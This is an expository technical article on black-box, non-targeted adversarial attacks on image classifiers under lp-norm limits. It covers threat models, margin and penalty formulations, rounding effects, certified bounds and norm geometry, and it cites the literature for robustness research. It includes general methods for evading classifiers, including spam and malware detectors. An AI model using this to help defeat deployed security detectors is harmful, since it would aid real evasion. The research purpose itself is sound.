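# Black-box non-targeted adversarial perturbations under lp-norm constraints

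## Classifiers, adversarial examples and what the attacker can see

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give a different answer. Researchers usually test these perturbations on image classifiers. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) describe a network that labels a photograph "tiger cat" and then, after slight changes to the pixel values, labels it "bus". In the black-box, non-targeted version of the problem, the attacker cannot look inside the classifier, and any wrong answer counts as success. The change must also stay within a size limit, measured by an lp norm, which is a mathematical measure of length. Researchers study the problem partly as a security test and partly because the change might reveal which parts of an image a classifier's answer depends on.

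### Images, scores and boundaries

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness that researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. If d is the length of the list, an image x is a vector of d numbers in [0, 1] or, equivalently, a point in a d-dimensional cube.

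A classifier is a function that takes such a vector and returns one score per class. Many neural networks end with a step called softmax, which turns raw scores z₁, …, z_k into positive numbers that add up to 1. The score of class j becomes exp(z_j) divided by the sum of exp(z_r) over all classes r. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "fox" and "bus" become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, here "cat". A cat score of 0.999 would produce the same label, so someone who sees only the label cannot tell how far the top score is ahead of the others.

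The decision boundary can be pictured using images with only two pixels. Each possible image is a point in a square, with one pixel's brightness on each axis. Colouring the points by predicted label divides the square into regions, and a class may have more than one region. The borders between regions are the decision boundary, where the two highest scores tie. A small change to an image near a border can change its label. The two-pixel picture is misleading in that it has few directions to move in. With 784 or 150,528 dimensions there are vastly more, and a border can be far away in almost all of them but very near in a few.

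### Adversarial examples and the attacker's goal

The added vector δ is called the perturbation, and the changed image is x + δ. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples broadly, as inputs designed to force a machine-learning system into an erroneous output. Image research mostly uses a narrower working definition, in which x + δ is close to x and the classifier misclassifies x + δ. This definition assumes that a small enough change doesn't alter the true class, so a picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat.

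Some papers count a prediction as wrong if it differs from the true class, others if it differs from the classifier's prediction on the original image. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), who surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK*, point out that the two definitions agree in practice because evaluations start from images that the classifier labels correctly.

A non-targeted attack on a photograph of a stop sign succeeds if the classifier returns any label other than "stop sign", such as "yield sign" or "balloon". A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns the particular wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. (Many papers write "untargeted" for non-targeted.) On the two-pixel map, the non-targeted attacker crosses whichever border is nearest, while the targeted attacker has to reach the chosen label's region, which may be on the far side of the square. *Wild Patterns*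 (Biggio and Roli, 2017) illustrates this with three classes. A blue point moves into the neighbouring red region when any error will do, and into the green region when the attacker has chosen green.

The non-targeted goal is never harder than the targeted one, and with only two classes they are the same. The new label also doesn't have to differ much in meaning from the correct one. ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in many of these experiments, has separate classes for tabby cats and tiger cats, and getting a classifier to mistake one for the other counts as a full success.

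### How researchers found them

Research on adversarial examples started outside image recognition. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when researchers studied how spammers could get past linear filters. A linear filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The spammer misspells words that count towards "spam" and inserts words typical of legitimate mail, starting with the words that have the largest weights so that the message needs few changes and stays readable.

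Nonlinear classifiers can also be evaded, although for some years it seemed plausible that they would resist. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study of a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive evasion strategy the researchers could think of worked on 0.025% of the malicious files. The researchers credited the detector's nonlinearity, but they had used an attack suited to linear classifiers. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, published in 2013 and posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues instead computed the gradient of the detector's score, which is how fast the score changes as each input number changes. They repeatedly changed the input in the direction that lowered the "malicious" score, within a limit on total change, and evaded both support vector machines (a popular classifier before deep learning) and neural networks.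 *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this procedure as the first demonstration that learning algorithms were vulnerable to evasion by optimisation, ahead of the work on deep networks.

That work came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), whose paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks* coined the term "adversarial examples". According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to visualise what deep networks had learned and were not thinking about security. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a prediction, expecting changes to the background or to the shape of the object. But when they altered a set of correctly classified photographs so that the network AlexNet labelled them "ostrich", a person could hardly tell the two versions apart.

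In Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiments, crafted changes to the images caused far more errors than larger random noise. For one small network, crafted changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square, on the 0-to-1 scale) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors. In another comparison, a classifier still got about half the digits right when random noise had made them hardly readable. Szegedy and colleagues also found that an example made for one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different images.

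*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed what is now called the linear explanation for why such small changes work. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ. If each pixel may move by at most ε, the most damaging choice moves every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With d pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the score then shifts by ε × m × d, which grows with d even though no pixel moves by more than ε. For ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the shift is about 0.8 with 784 inputs and about 150 with 150,528. Random noise does not accumulate like this because its positive and negative contributions to the score mostly cancel.

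Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25. The perturbation followed the signs of the weights and did not look to a human observer as if it had anything to do with 3s and 7s, which is early evidence that perturbations can be hard to interpret as explanations.

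The calculation is exact for linear classifiers, but it is less clear whether it explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough near an input for the same effect to appear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many linear pieces of the network's function, more than paths in random directions did. The paper presents this as falsifying the explanation's basic assumption. The result rules out the literal version, in which one linear piece contains both images, but the network could still be nearly linear along the path if the pieces have similar slopes.

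In later work, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged perturbations from several networks and found recognisable shapes, in one case those of a frog. Other factors may also contribute, according to the paper, so the cause of adversarial vulnerability is still open. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, still describe most state-of-the-art neural classifiers as susceptible to adversarial attacks.

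### Levels of access

Biggio et al. and Goodfellow et al. could compute gradients because they had the model's parameters, which is called white-box access. An attacker without the parameters can use only what the classifier returns. A query is one input submitted to the classifier, together with the output received.

| Access | What the attacker observes | What the attacker still has to know |
|---|---|---|
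| Parameters and gradients | Everything, including how each pixel affects each score | Nothing more about the model |
| Scores | A number for every class, or for the top few | Input format; a full set of scores gives the number of classes |
| Top label only | One class name per query | Input format; no class list if the goal is non-targeted |
| No queries | Nothing | Input format, the task, the kind of training data, a plausible class list |

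Names for these levels vary. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced "decision-based" for attacks that use only the model's final answer, and other papers use "hard-label" or "label-only". An attacker who cannot query the target model has to build the perturbation on a surrogate, a model of their own, and hope that it also fools the target. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark that implements 29 query-based attacks, also counts this as a black-box attack and calls it "transfer-based".

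Attacks need more queries when the classifier returns less information. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked one ImageNet classifier at three levels of feedback. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the class probabilities, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million with only the top label. These were targeted attacks using 2018 methods, so the ratios are more informative than the totals. Lee and colleagues now say label-only attacks take up to tens of thousands of queries.

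Biggio and Roli argue that a black-box attacker still knows something about the classifier. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows what it is for and that its inputs are pixels, and so can roughly guess its training data. An animal classifier, for example, was trained on pictures of animals. Without some knowledge of this kind, the attacker could not choose changes that might affect the output. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that analyzes a program's behavior as it runs. Adding code that never executes will not affect this detector, however many queries the attacker makes.

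A non-targeted attacker does not need a list of the classes, because they only have to notice that the answer is no longer the original one. Ilyas and colleagues describe a commercial image service with several thousand labels and no published list of them. A targeted attacker of such a service would have to find out that the desired label exists.

Carlini and colleagues observe that research on adversarial examples commonly assumes, often implicitly, that the attacker can edit the model's input features directly, which for images means the pixels. A working system may preprocess an upload by resizing, cropping or compressing it before the network receives it, and any of these steps can alter a carefully tuned δ. An experiment that feeds x + δ straight into the network therefore assumes that the attacker knows the input format and controls the exact values, even if the attacker has no other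 knowledge or access.

### Why study an attacker who sees less

Restricted access resembles what an outsider gets through an interface. Brendel and colleagues argue that real applications rarely expose scores, and Lee and colleagues call the label-only case the most realistic. Suya and colleagues mention a face-recognition tool that returns only "match" or "mismatch". Queries can also cost money or run into rate limits, but someone who holds a model on their own hardware inside an encrypted enclave may be able to query it without limit while the parameters stay hidden.

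The other reason is that some defences leave the decision boundary roughly where it was and only make the gradient useless, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a defence might round every pixel to a few coarse levels before classification, which makes the score a step function of the input. The slope is zero on each step, so an attack that follows the slope stops at once, even though the score still falls from one step to the next. An attacker can find the direction in which it falls without any gradient by comparing the outputs at well-separated inputs.

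*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model, and found that seven relied on gradients being broken or uninformative. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) lists black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a sign of gradient masking, since an attacker with more information should do at least as well.

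Brendel and colleagues note that some kinds of masking, such as randomness inside the model or a flat plateau of scores around each input, also spoil a gradient that the attacker estimates from scores. They expect attacks that use only the label to be more robust to such defences, and they showed that theirs succeeds against one of them, defensive distillation.

A successful black-box attack proves that adversarial examples exist, whatever the defence does to gradients, but a failed one proves much less, because black-box attacks are slow and sensitive to their settings, and the search may have run out of queries. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise designers to assume an attacker who knows the whole defence, because robustness against that attacker implies robustness against one who sees only scores or labels, while the converse does not hold.

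## Writing the attack as an optimisation problem

Researchers state the attack in two standard ways. The minimum-norm problem asks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fixed-budget problem sets a size limit in advance and asks for any perturbation within that limit that changes the class. Both can be written with a quantity called the margin. If f_j(x) is the classifier's score for class j on input x, and y is the original class, the margin is

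m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), where the maximum runs over every class j except y.

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "fox" and "bus", the margin of "cat" is 1. The margin is positive when the classifier predicts y, zero on the decision boundary, and negative when another class scores higher than y.

### The two standard problems

The minimum-norm problem is to find the perturbation δ that

minimises ‖δ‖ₚ subject to m(x + δ) < 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

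Here ‖δ‖ₚ is the lp norm, which is the straight-line length of δ for p = 2 and the largest change to any one coordinate for p = ∞. The last condition keeps every pixel within its valid range. Szegedy and colleagues posed a targeted version of this problem for the l2 norm, asking for the closest image that the network puts in a chosen class. They noted that the closest image may not be unique and is generally hard to find exactly. There is no smallest δ with a negative margin, because an attacker can always stop a little nearer to the border, so the "minimum" means the distance to the border.

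The fixed-budget problem is to find the δ that

minimises m(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

The attacker can stop as soon as the margin drops below zero. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) state the problem this way in *Sparse-RS*, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help.

An attacker who can solve the fixed-budget problem can use bisection to find the smallest successful budget, which is the minimum norm. Bisection works because raising ε only adds to the allowed perturbations, so the lowest reachable margin cannot rise. If the nearest border is 0.12 away, every budget below 0.12 fails and every budget above it succeeds. Under the l∞ norm, the answer lies between 0 and 1, and ten tests narrow it down to within 0.001. This requires a reliable fixed-budget solver. If the solver misses a solution at 0.15, the bisection searches only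 larger budgets and returns too large an answer.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) instead adjusts ε during a single run. As *HO-FMN* (2024) describes the procedure, it starts with no perturbation and no limit. One step shrinks ε for as long as the classifier gives a wrong answer, and another moves δ towards the region of wrong answers while keeping it within the current ε. This attack uses gradients, but tightening the limit after each success doesn't depend on them.

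### The original class and the loss

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the true class as the reference label y, while Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, say that attacks typically use the original prediction. The choice matters only for images that the classifier already gets wrong, for which δ = 0 solves the true-label version. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attack that can pick the easiest wrong class needs no change for the other 20% of images. In the version that uses the prediction, the attacker still has to perturb these images, and might correct the error by doing so. A black-box attacker with an unlabelled image has only the prediction, which can be obtained with one query.

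Instead of the margin, an attacker could use cross-entropy, the loss that developers commonly minimise to train a classifier. For class y it is −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax score of y, and a non-targeted attacker would try to increase it. However, no fixed value of cross-entropy marks success. When p_y is 0.4, for example, the label is unchanged if the other two classes have 0.35 and 0.25, but it has changed if another class has 0.6. The margin changes sign exactly when the label changes, and Croce and colleagues use it for non-targeted attacks. For targeted attacks they minimise the cross-entropy of the target class.

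Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses in targeted attacks on MNIST, using gradient descent. With randomly chosen targets and one way of keeping pixels in range, a margin loss on the raw scores produced perturbations with an average l2 norm of 3.47, against 4.35 for cross-entropy. Both succeeded on every image, but the same margin computed from softmax probabilities succeeded on only 44%. When one class scores far above the others, small changes to the image barely alter the softmax probabilities.

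A black-box attacker who receives probabilities can often undo the flattening by taking logarithms. Softmax divides every exp(z_j) by the same sum, so log p_y − log p_j equals the raw difference z_y − z_j. In the cat and fox example, the probabilities 0.67 and 0.24 give a difference of about 1, which is the original gap. This only works if the classifier returns enough digits, because the attacker can recover almost nothing from an answer of 1.000 for one class and 0.000 for all the others.

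### Which wrong class is nearest

The images outside class y are simply all the images that the classifier puts in some other class. The smallest non-targeted perturbation is therefore the smallest of the targeted ones:

r = min r_t over all classes t except y,

where r_t is the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier answer t. Carlini and Wagner accordingly describe a non-targeted attack as a more efficient, and often less accurate, way of attacking towards every class and keeping the closest result. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes the full procedure takes 999 targeted attacks per image, and they sampled 100 random targets instead. A black-box attacker would pay for each of those attacks in queries.

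One tempting shortcut is to aim only at the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score, but its border need not be the nearest. Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and three classes with linear scores:

f_A = 2, f_B = 1.4 + x₁, f_C = 0.4 + 5x₂.

At x = (0.2, 0.2) the scores of A, B and C are 2, 1.6 and 1.4, so the predicted class is A and the runner-up is B. Raising x₁ by 0.4 makes B's score equal to A's. C's score is lower than B's, but it rises five times as fast with x₂ as B's does with x₁, so raising x₂ by only 0.12 makes it equal to A's. Each perturbation changes a single pixel, so its l1, l2 and l∞ norms are equal. The non-targeted minimum is 0.12 under all three norms, although the boundary with the runner-up is 0.4 away.

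An attack that lowers the margin in small steps fails on this example. The margin depends only on the strongest rival, which is B at the start. Raising x₂ by 0.03 lifts C to 1.55, still below B, so the margin stays at 0.4. Raising x₁ lowers the margin at once, so the attack keeps raising x₁. With an l∞ budget of 0.3, it ends at x₁ = 0.5 with a margin of 0.1 and fails, even though the budget is more than twice what a successful attack needs. An attacker does better by trying a large change to x₂, since raising it by 0.3 lifts C to 2.9, or by targeting C. Scionis and colleagues use targeted runs to steer the search in this way, and accept any wrong class the run reaches.

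The same thing happens with real networks. In one comparison, researchers ran five gradient-based attacks on a photograph of a ship from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Four attacks changed the classification to "airplane", using perturbations with l2 norms between 1.29 and 1.40. Pintor's attack reached "dog" with a norm of 1.03, about a fifth smaller than the lowest of the others. On another ship, the five attacks ended in four different classes, and Pintor's attack did not find the smallest perturbation. It reached "airplane" with a norm of 1.18, while another attack reached "automobile" with a norm of 0.92.

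### Adding the norm as a penalty

Gradient methods handle a single quantity more easily than a quantity with conditions attached, so many attacks combine the size of δ and the goal of changing the label in one sum. Carlini and Wagner minimise

‖δ‖ₚ + c · g(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ,

where g is a loss that is zero or less exactly when the attack has succeeded, and c is a positive weight. They wrote g for targeted attacks. *CAAD 2018* (2018) gives the non-targeted version, which in its simplest setting is the margin with negative values replaced by zero. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, put the weight on the norm instead and minimise

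(m(x + δ) − T)² + λ‖δ‖₂²,

where T is a chosen margin below zero. (Their full method adds a perceptual penalty.) Since λ multiplies the norm and c multiplies the loss, raising λ has roughly the effect of lowering c.

The attacker has to search for the weight λ, because it sets the trade-off between margin and distance but doesn't guarantee success or fix the size of δ. Suppose the margin starts at 4 and falls by 1 for each unit of l2 distance, and T = −2. Moving a distance r makes the sum (6 − r)² + λr², which is smallest at r = 6/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the attack stops at r = 3, where the margin is still 1 and the label hasn't changed. With λ = 0.1 it succeeds but moves 5.45 when 4 would have been enough. It stops exactly on the border when λ = 0.5. For an image whose margin starts at 8, that happens at λ = 0.25, so a weight that works for one image can fail on another.

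Carlini and Wagner found the same sensitivity when they varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. They recommend the smallest c that works. In their tests, 70% of the time this gave a perturbation within 5% of the best that any c produced, and 98% of the time it was within 30%. To find c when they compared losses, they ran 20 rounds of bisection, each with 10,000 steps of gradient descent, for a total of 200,000 steps per image. A black-box attacker who has to estimate each gradient would need at least that many queries. A norm limit has the advantage of being in the units the attacker cares about. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same complaint about penalty weights in deep learning generally, and add that choosing a poor weight amounts to solving the wrong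 problem.

Even a good search for λ may not find the solution for a given perturbation budget. Elliott and colleagues describe their penalised problem as equivalent to minimising the margin term inside a ball of some radius. This is correct in one direction. If the penalised solution has norm r, no perturbation of norm r or less has a lower margin term, because its penalised sum would also be lower. The converse, that every budget has a λ that produces its solution, needs convexity, meaning roughly that the functions are bowl-shaped. Neural networks are not convex in general, and Szegedy and colleagues already noted that their own penalty method was only approximate for that reason.

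A small table of invented numbers shows how a solution can drop out.

| Norm of δ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest margin at that norm | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −6 |
| Margin + λ × norm | 3 | 2.5 + λ | −0.5 + 2λ | −6 + 3λ |

The smallest successful perturbation has norm 2, but the lowest sum is in the last column for every λ below 3 and in the first for every λ above 3. The attacker therefore gets either an unnecessarily large perturbation or none at all. Ramirez and colleagues prove that this happens when minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The correct solution, arcsin ε, lies inside the interval, but every weight leads to an endpoint.

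Replacing negative margins with zero avoids this problem. In the table, the clamped margins are 3, 2.5, 0 and 0. The sum of the norm and c times the clamped margin is then 3c, 1 + 2.5c, 2 and 3, so the perturbation with norm 2 has the smallest sum for every c above 2/3. Carlini and Wagner claim that some c makes their penalised problem match the original one. This holds as long as the margin doesn't flatten out just before it reaches zero, and Ramirez and colleagues likewise exempt penalties that apply only when a condition is violated. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also notes a practical benefit. Once the label has changed, the clamped loss is zero and the algorithm minimises only the distance.

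All of this concerns the best solution of the penalised problem, which gradient descent may not find. According to Carlini and Wagner, a large c makes the first steps too greedy. These steps reduce the loss as fast as possible without regard to distance, and the search ends with a worse perturbation.

### Valid images and whole-number pixels

Without the condition x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ, an attack could produce a pixel brighter than white. The simplest way to enforce it is clipping, which replaces any value above 1 by 1 and any value below 0 by 0. Clipping never increases the norm, since the original pixel was within the range, but it can weaken the perturbation enough that the model predicts the original label again. The attack therefore has to take the range into account during the search. One method that Carlini and Wagner examined puts the clipping inside the loss. If the search pushes a pixel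 to 1.4, small changes to that pixel don't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and it can get stuck there. Their preferred method rewrites each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, and searches over w. A black-box attack by random search can enforce the range more easily, because it can propose only valid images and compare their scores.

Rounding is a more serious obstacle. Ordinary image files store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on the 0-to-1 scale the allowed values are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. Most attacks treat brightness as continuous, so saving the result as an image file rounds each pixel to the nearest allowed value. If the original image was already on this grid and every entry of δ is smaller in magnitude than 1/510, rounding restores the original image exactly.

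*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) tested 20 published attack and verification tools with their default settings and counted successes before and after rounding. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes after rounding. Five of the ImageNet results follow.

| Attack | What it uses | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, l2 | Gradients | 100% | 10% |
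| Boundary Attack | Labels | 100% | 28% |
| NES-PGD | Scores | 100% | 53% |
| Bandits | Scores | 94% | 11% |
| GenAttack | Scores | 100% | 91% |

Bu and colleagues caution that comparisons between tools may be unfair, because models and settings differed. The losses from rounding are still large enough to matter to anyone reading a success rate. Carlini and Wagner called the effect of rounding slight, but they then repaired their images with a search that changed one pixel value at a time, and this repair never failed. Bu and colleagues measured success after rounding without any such repair.

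Rounding is especially likely to undo minimum-norm attacks because they search for images right at the decision border. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a Carlini–Wagner example made with no required lead over the original class may revert to that class after any further slight change. An attacker can require a lead of κ, so that the search continues until the margin reaches −κ, but this makes the perturbation larger. The attacker can also search only among images with whole-number pixel values. In tests by Bu and colleagues, rounding did not reduce the success of the basic iterative method, a gradient attack that changes pixels in whole-number steps. If a black-box attacker submits every query as an ordinary image file, the pixels are rounded before classification, so any successful image has already survived rounding.

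Black-box attacks also have a query limit, which restricts the search but doesn't change which perturbations are valid. As Fu and colleagues define the problem, the attacker must find a perturbation of norm at most ε using at most n queries, or the attack fails. Croce and colleagues, for example, allowed 10,000 queries per image in their main ImageNet comparison.

### Upper and lower bounds

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distance, so a successful perturbation of norm 0.5 proves that the minimum is at most 0.5. A better attack can only lower this bound. Scionis and colleagues run a pool of attacks and keep the smallest distance for each image, which gives a tighter upper bound than any single attack in the pool. A failed attack gives no bound. In the two-pixel example, the attack failed at a budget of 0.3 even though the minimum was 0.12. Making more queries cannot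 prove that no adversarial image exists within the budget, because a finite number of queries leaves other images untested, and any of those might have a different label unless there is some guarantee about how fast the scores can change.

A lower bound needs certification, a proof that no perturbation below a given size changes the label. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a verifier called Reluplex, which takes a network's weights and either proves that a given ball around an image contains no adversarial example or returns one. They bisected the interval between zero and the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack until it was narrower than 0.001. This gave the true targeted minimum to within that precision and showed how far off the attack had been.

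On a small MNIST network, the attack's l∞ distances averaged 0.042, close to the proven minimum average of 0.038, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower. Carlini and colleagues attribute these gaps to gradient descent, which moved away from the nearest adversarial example at the start and ended at a more distant one. Starting from random nearby points did not help much. When the attack did badly for one target class, it often did badly for others on the same image, so taking the smallest result over all targets may not correct the error.

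These averages cover only 38 of the 90 image-and-target pairs, because the verifier ran out of time on the rest. The network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons, and Carlini and colleagues say that sound verification could handle only a few hundred nodes at the time. Faster methods certify a distance smaller than the true minimum. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared such certificates with attacks on ten MNIST images. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), the certified l∞ distance was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which the attack succeeded. The true minimum lies between the two. The small-network results suggest that it is usually closer to the attack's distance, but those were different networks, so the comparison is indirect.

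Lower bounds matter most for claims about defences, where a larger attack distance might only mean that the attack works less well against the defended network. Carlini and colleagues tested adversarial training on 35 image-and-target pairs for which the verifier had finished on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network. The average proven minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can change that result for those pairs, but the verifier needed the network's weights, which a black-box attacker does not have.

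## What each lp norm allows and what perturbation it produces

The smallest perturbation that changes a label depends on the norm used to measure it. For the same image and classifier, an attacker with an l∞ limit tends to change every pixel slightly, while one with an l1 limit changes a few pixels a lot. Most of this difference comes from the geometry of the norms, and a short calculation for a linear classifier shows why.

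### Four measures of size

The usual measures of a perturbation with entries δ₁, …, δ_d are as follows. The last column gives their values for δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0).

| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of entries that are not zero | how many coordinates change | 2 |
| l1 | \|δ₁\| + … + \|δ_d\| | total change | 0.7 |
| l2 | √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) | straight-line distance | 0.5 |
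| l∞ | largest \|δᵢ\| | biggest change to one coordinate | 0.4 |

The l1 and l2 norms are given by the formula (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p) with p = 1 and p = 2, and the l∞ norm is its limit as p grows. A coordinate is one number in the image, so recolouring a single pixel can change three coordinates. For l0, some papers count changed pixels rather than changed coordinates.

The l0 count is not strictly a norm, because a norm has to double when δ doubles. Doubling the example gives (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0), which still changes two coordinates. Under an l0 limit, therefore, only the valid range restricts how far a coordinate moves, so a chosen pixel may go from black to white.

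The ball of radius ε is the set of all perturbations of size at most ε. With two coordinates, the l2 ball is a disc, the l∞ ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes, and the l1 ball is a square standing on one corner. With three coordinates, they become a sphere, a cube and an octahedron. Every coordinate has moved by the full ε at a corner of the l∞ ball, but only one has moved at a corner of the l1 ball. An l0 limit of one coordinate allows only the points on the axes. This set isn't convex, because the midpoint between a perturbation that changes only the first coordinate and one that changes only the second is a perturbation that changes both.

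The norms bound one another. If δ changes k coordinates,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √k · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ k · ‖δ‖∞.

When δ changes only one coordinate, all of these norms are equal. The gaps between them are widest when all d coordinates change by the same amount, and they can be very wide for images. A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528, and the square root of d is about 388. An l∞ budget of 4/255 therefore permits an l2 norm of up to 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1, which is reached when every coordinate moves by four of the 255 brightness steps. Changing only 37 coordinates from 0 to 1 gives about the same l2 norm, but an l∞ norm of 1.

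### The customary budgets

Most published experiments use a handful of budgets.

| Dataset | d | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 at 224 × 224 | 4/255 | 2 | 255 |

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted the CIFAR-10 budgets for l∞ and l2, and the ImageNet budget for l∞, for its public leaderboard of defended classifiers. These budgets came from earlier papers, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses all six numbers. Croce and Hein (2021) chose the l1 budget of 12 in *Mind the Box* to match Maini and colleagues (2020). The numbers are conventions that nobody derived from a measured limit of human vision.

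ImageNet classifiers accept images of different sizes, and the leaderboard applies an l∞ limit of 4/255 to all of them because this limit restricts each coordinate separately. An l2 or l1 budget is harder to reuse across image sizes. Doubling an image's width and height multiplies d by four, so the same change to every coordinate has twice the l2 norm and four times the l1 norm.

None of the three CIFAR-10 balls contains another. Moving every coordinate by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of 1.74 and an l1 norm of 96.4, both far above their budgets. An l1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change twelve coordinates from 0 to 1, which neither the l2 nor the l∞ budget permits. A classifier can therefore resist one kind of perturbation and fail against another. Croce and Hein attacked a network trained on l∞ perturbations. It classified 83.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, 48.1% under the l∞ attack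 and 59.8% under the l2 attack, but only 7.7% under the l1 attack.

The l1 budgets are useful mainly to an attacker who concentrates the change on a few coordinates. Spreading the ImageNet budget of 255 evenly over a 224 × 224 image would change each coordinate by 0.0017. This is less than half a brightness step, so rounding would erase the perturbation.

Some researchers dispute the customary values. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically large for CIFAR-10, because simple detection algorithms recognise the attacked images almost perfectly, while other attacks with similar success rates are much harder to detect. Even if the budget is a poor model of a real attacker, the attack reveals just as much about the distance to the decision boundary. Scionis and colleagues object to relying on any single budget. When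 they varied ε under the l∞ norm, all ten ImageNet models they compared moved at least two places in the ranking.

### The distance to a linear boundary

If the margin is a linear function of the image, adding δ changes it by w·δ, where wᵢ is the rate at which the margin changes with coordinate i. For two classes with linear scores, w is the difference between their weight vectors. An attacker starting from an image with margin m reaches the decision boundary when w·δ = −m.

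Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The lq norm in this inequality is called the dual of the lp norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, and l1 and l∞ are duals of each other. To lower the margin by m, the attacker therefore needs ‖δ‖ₚ to be at least m/‖w‖_q. Some δ always achieves equality, so the distance to the boundary is

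r = m / ‖w‖_q.

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) uses the same argument to find the largest increase in a linearised loss. The perturbation that achieves equality differs for each norm, and Croce and Hein list the three cases in *Mind the Box*.

An l∞ limit of r lets each coordinate change by up to r, independently of the others. The best perturbation moves every coordinate by the full r, following the sign pattern that Goodfellow and colleagues used, and reduces the margin by r‖w‖₁.

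An l1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates at r. Each unit of change to coordinate i lowers the margin by |wᵢ|, so the attacker should change only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. This lowers the margin by r‖w‖∞.

The l2 limit also applies to all coordinates together, but it bounds the sum of the squared changes. Enlarging a change that is already large adds more to this sum than enlarging a small one by the same amount. The margin therefore falls most, by r‖w‖₂, when every coordinate with nonzero weight changes in proportion to its weight.

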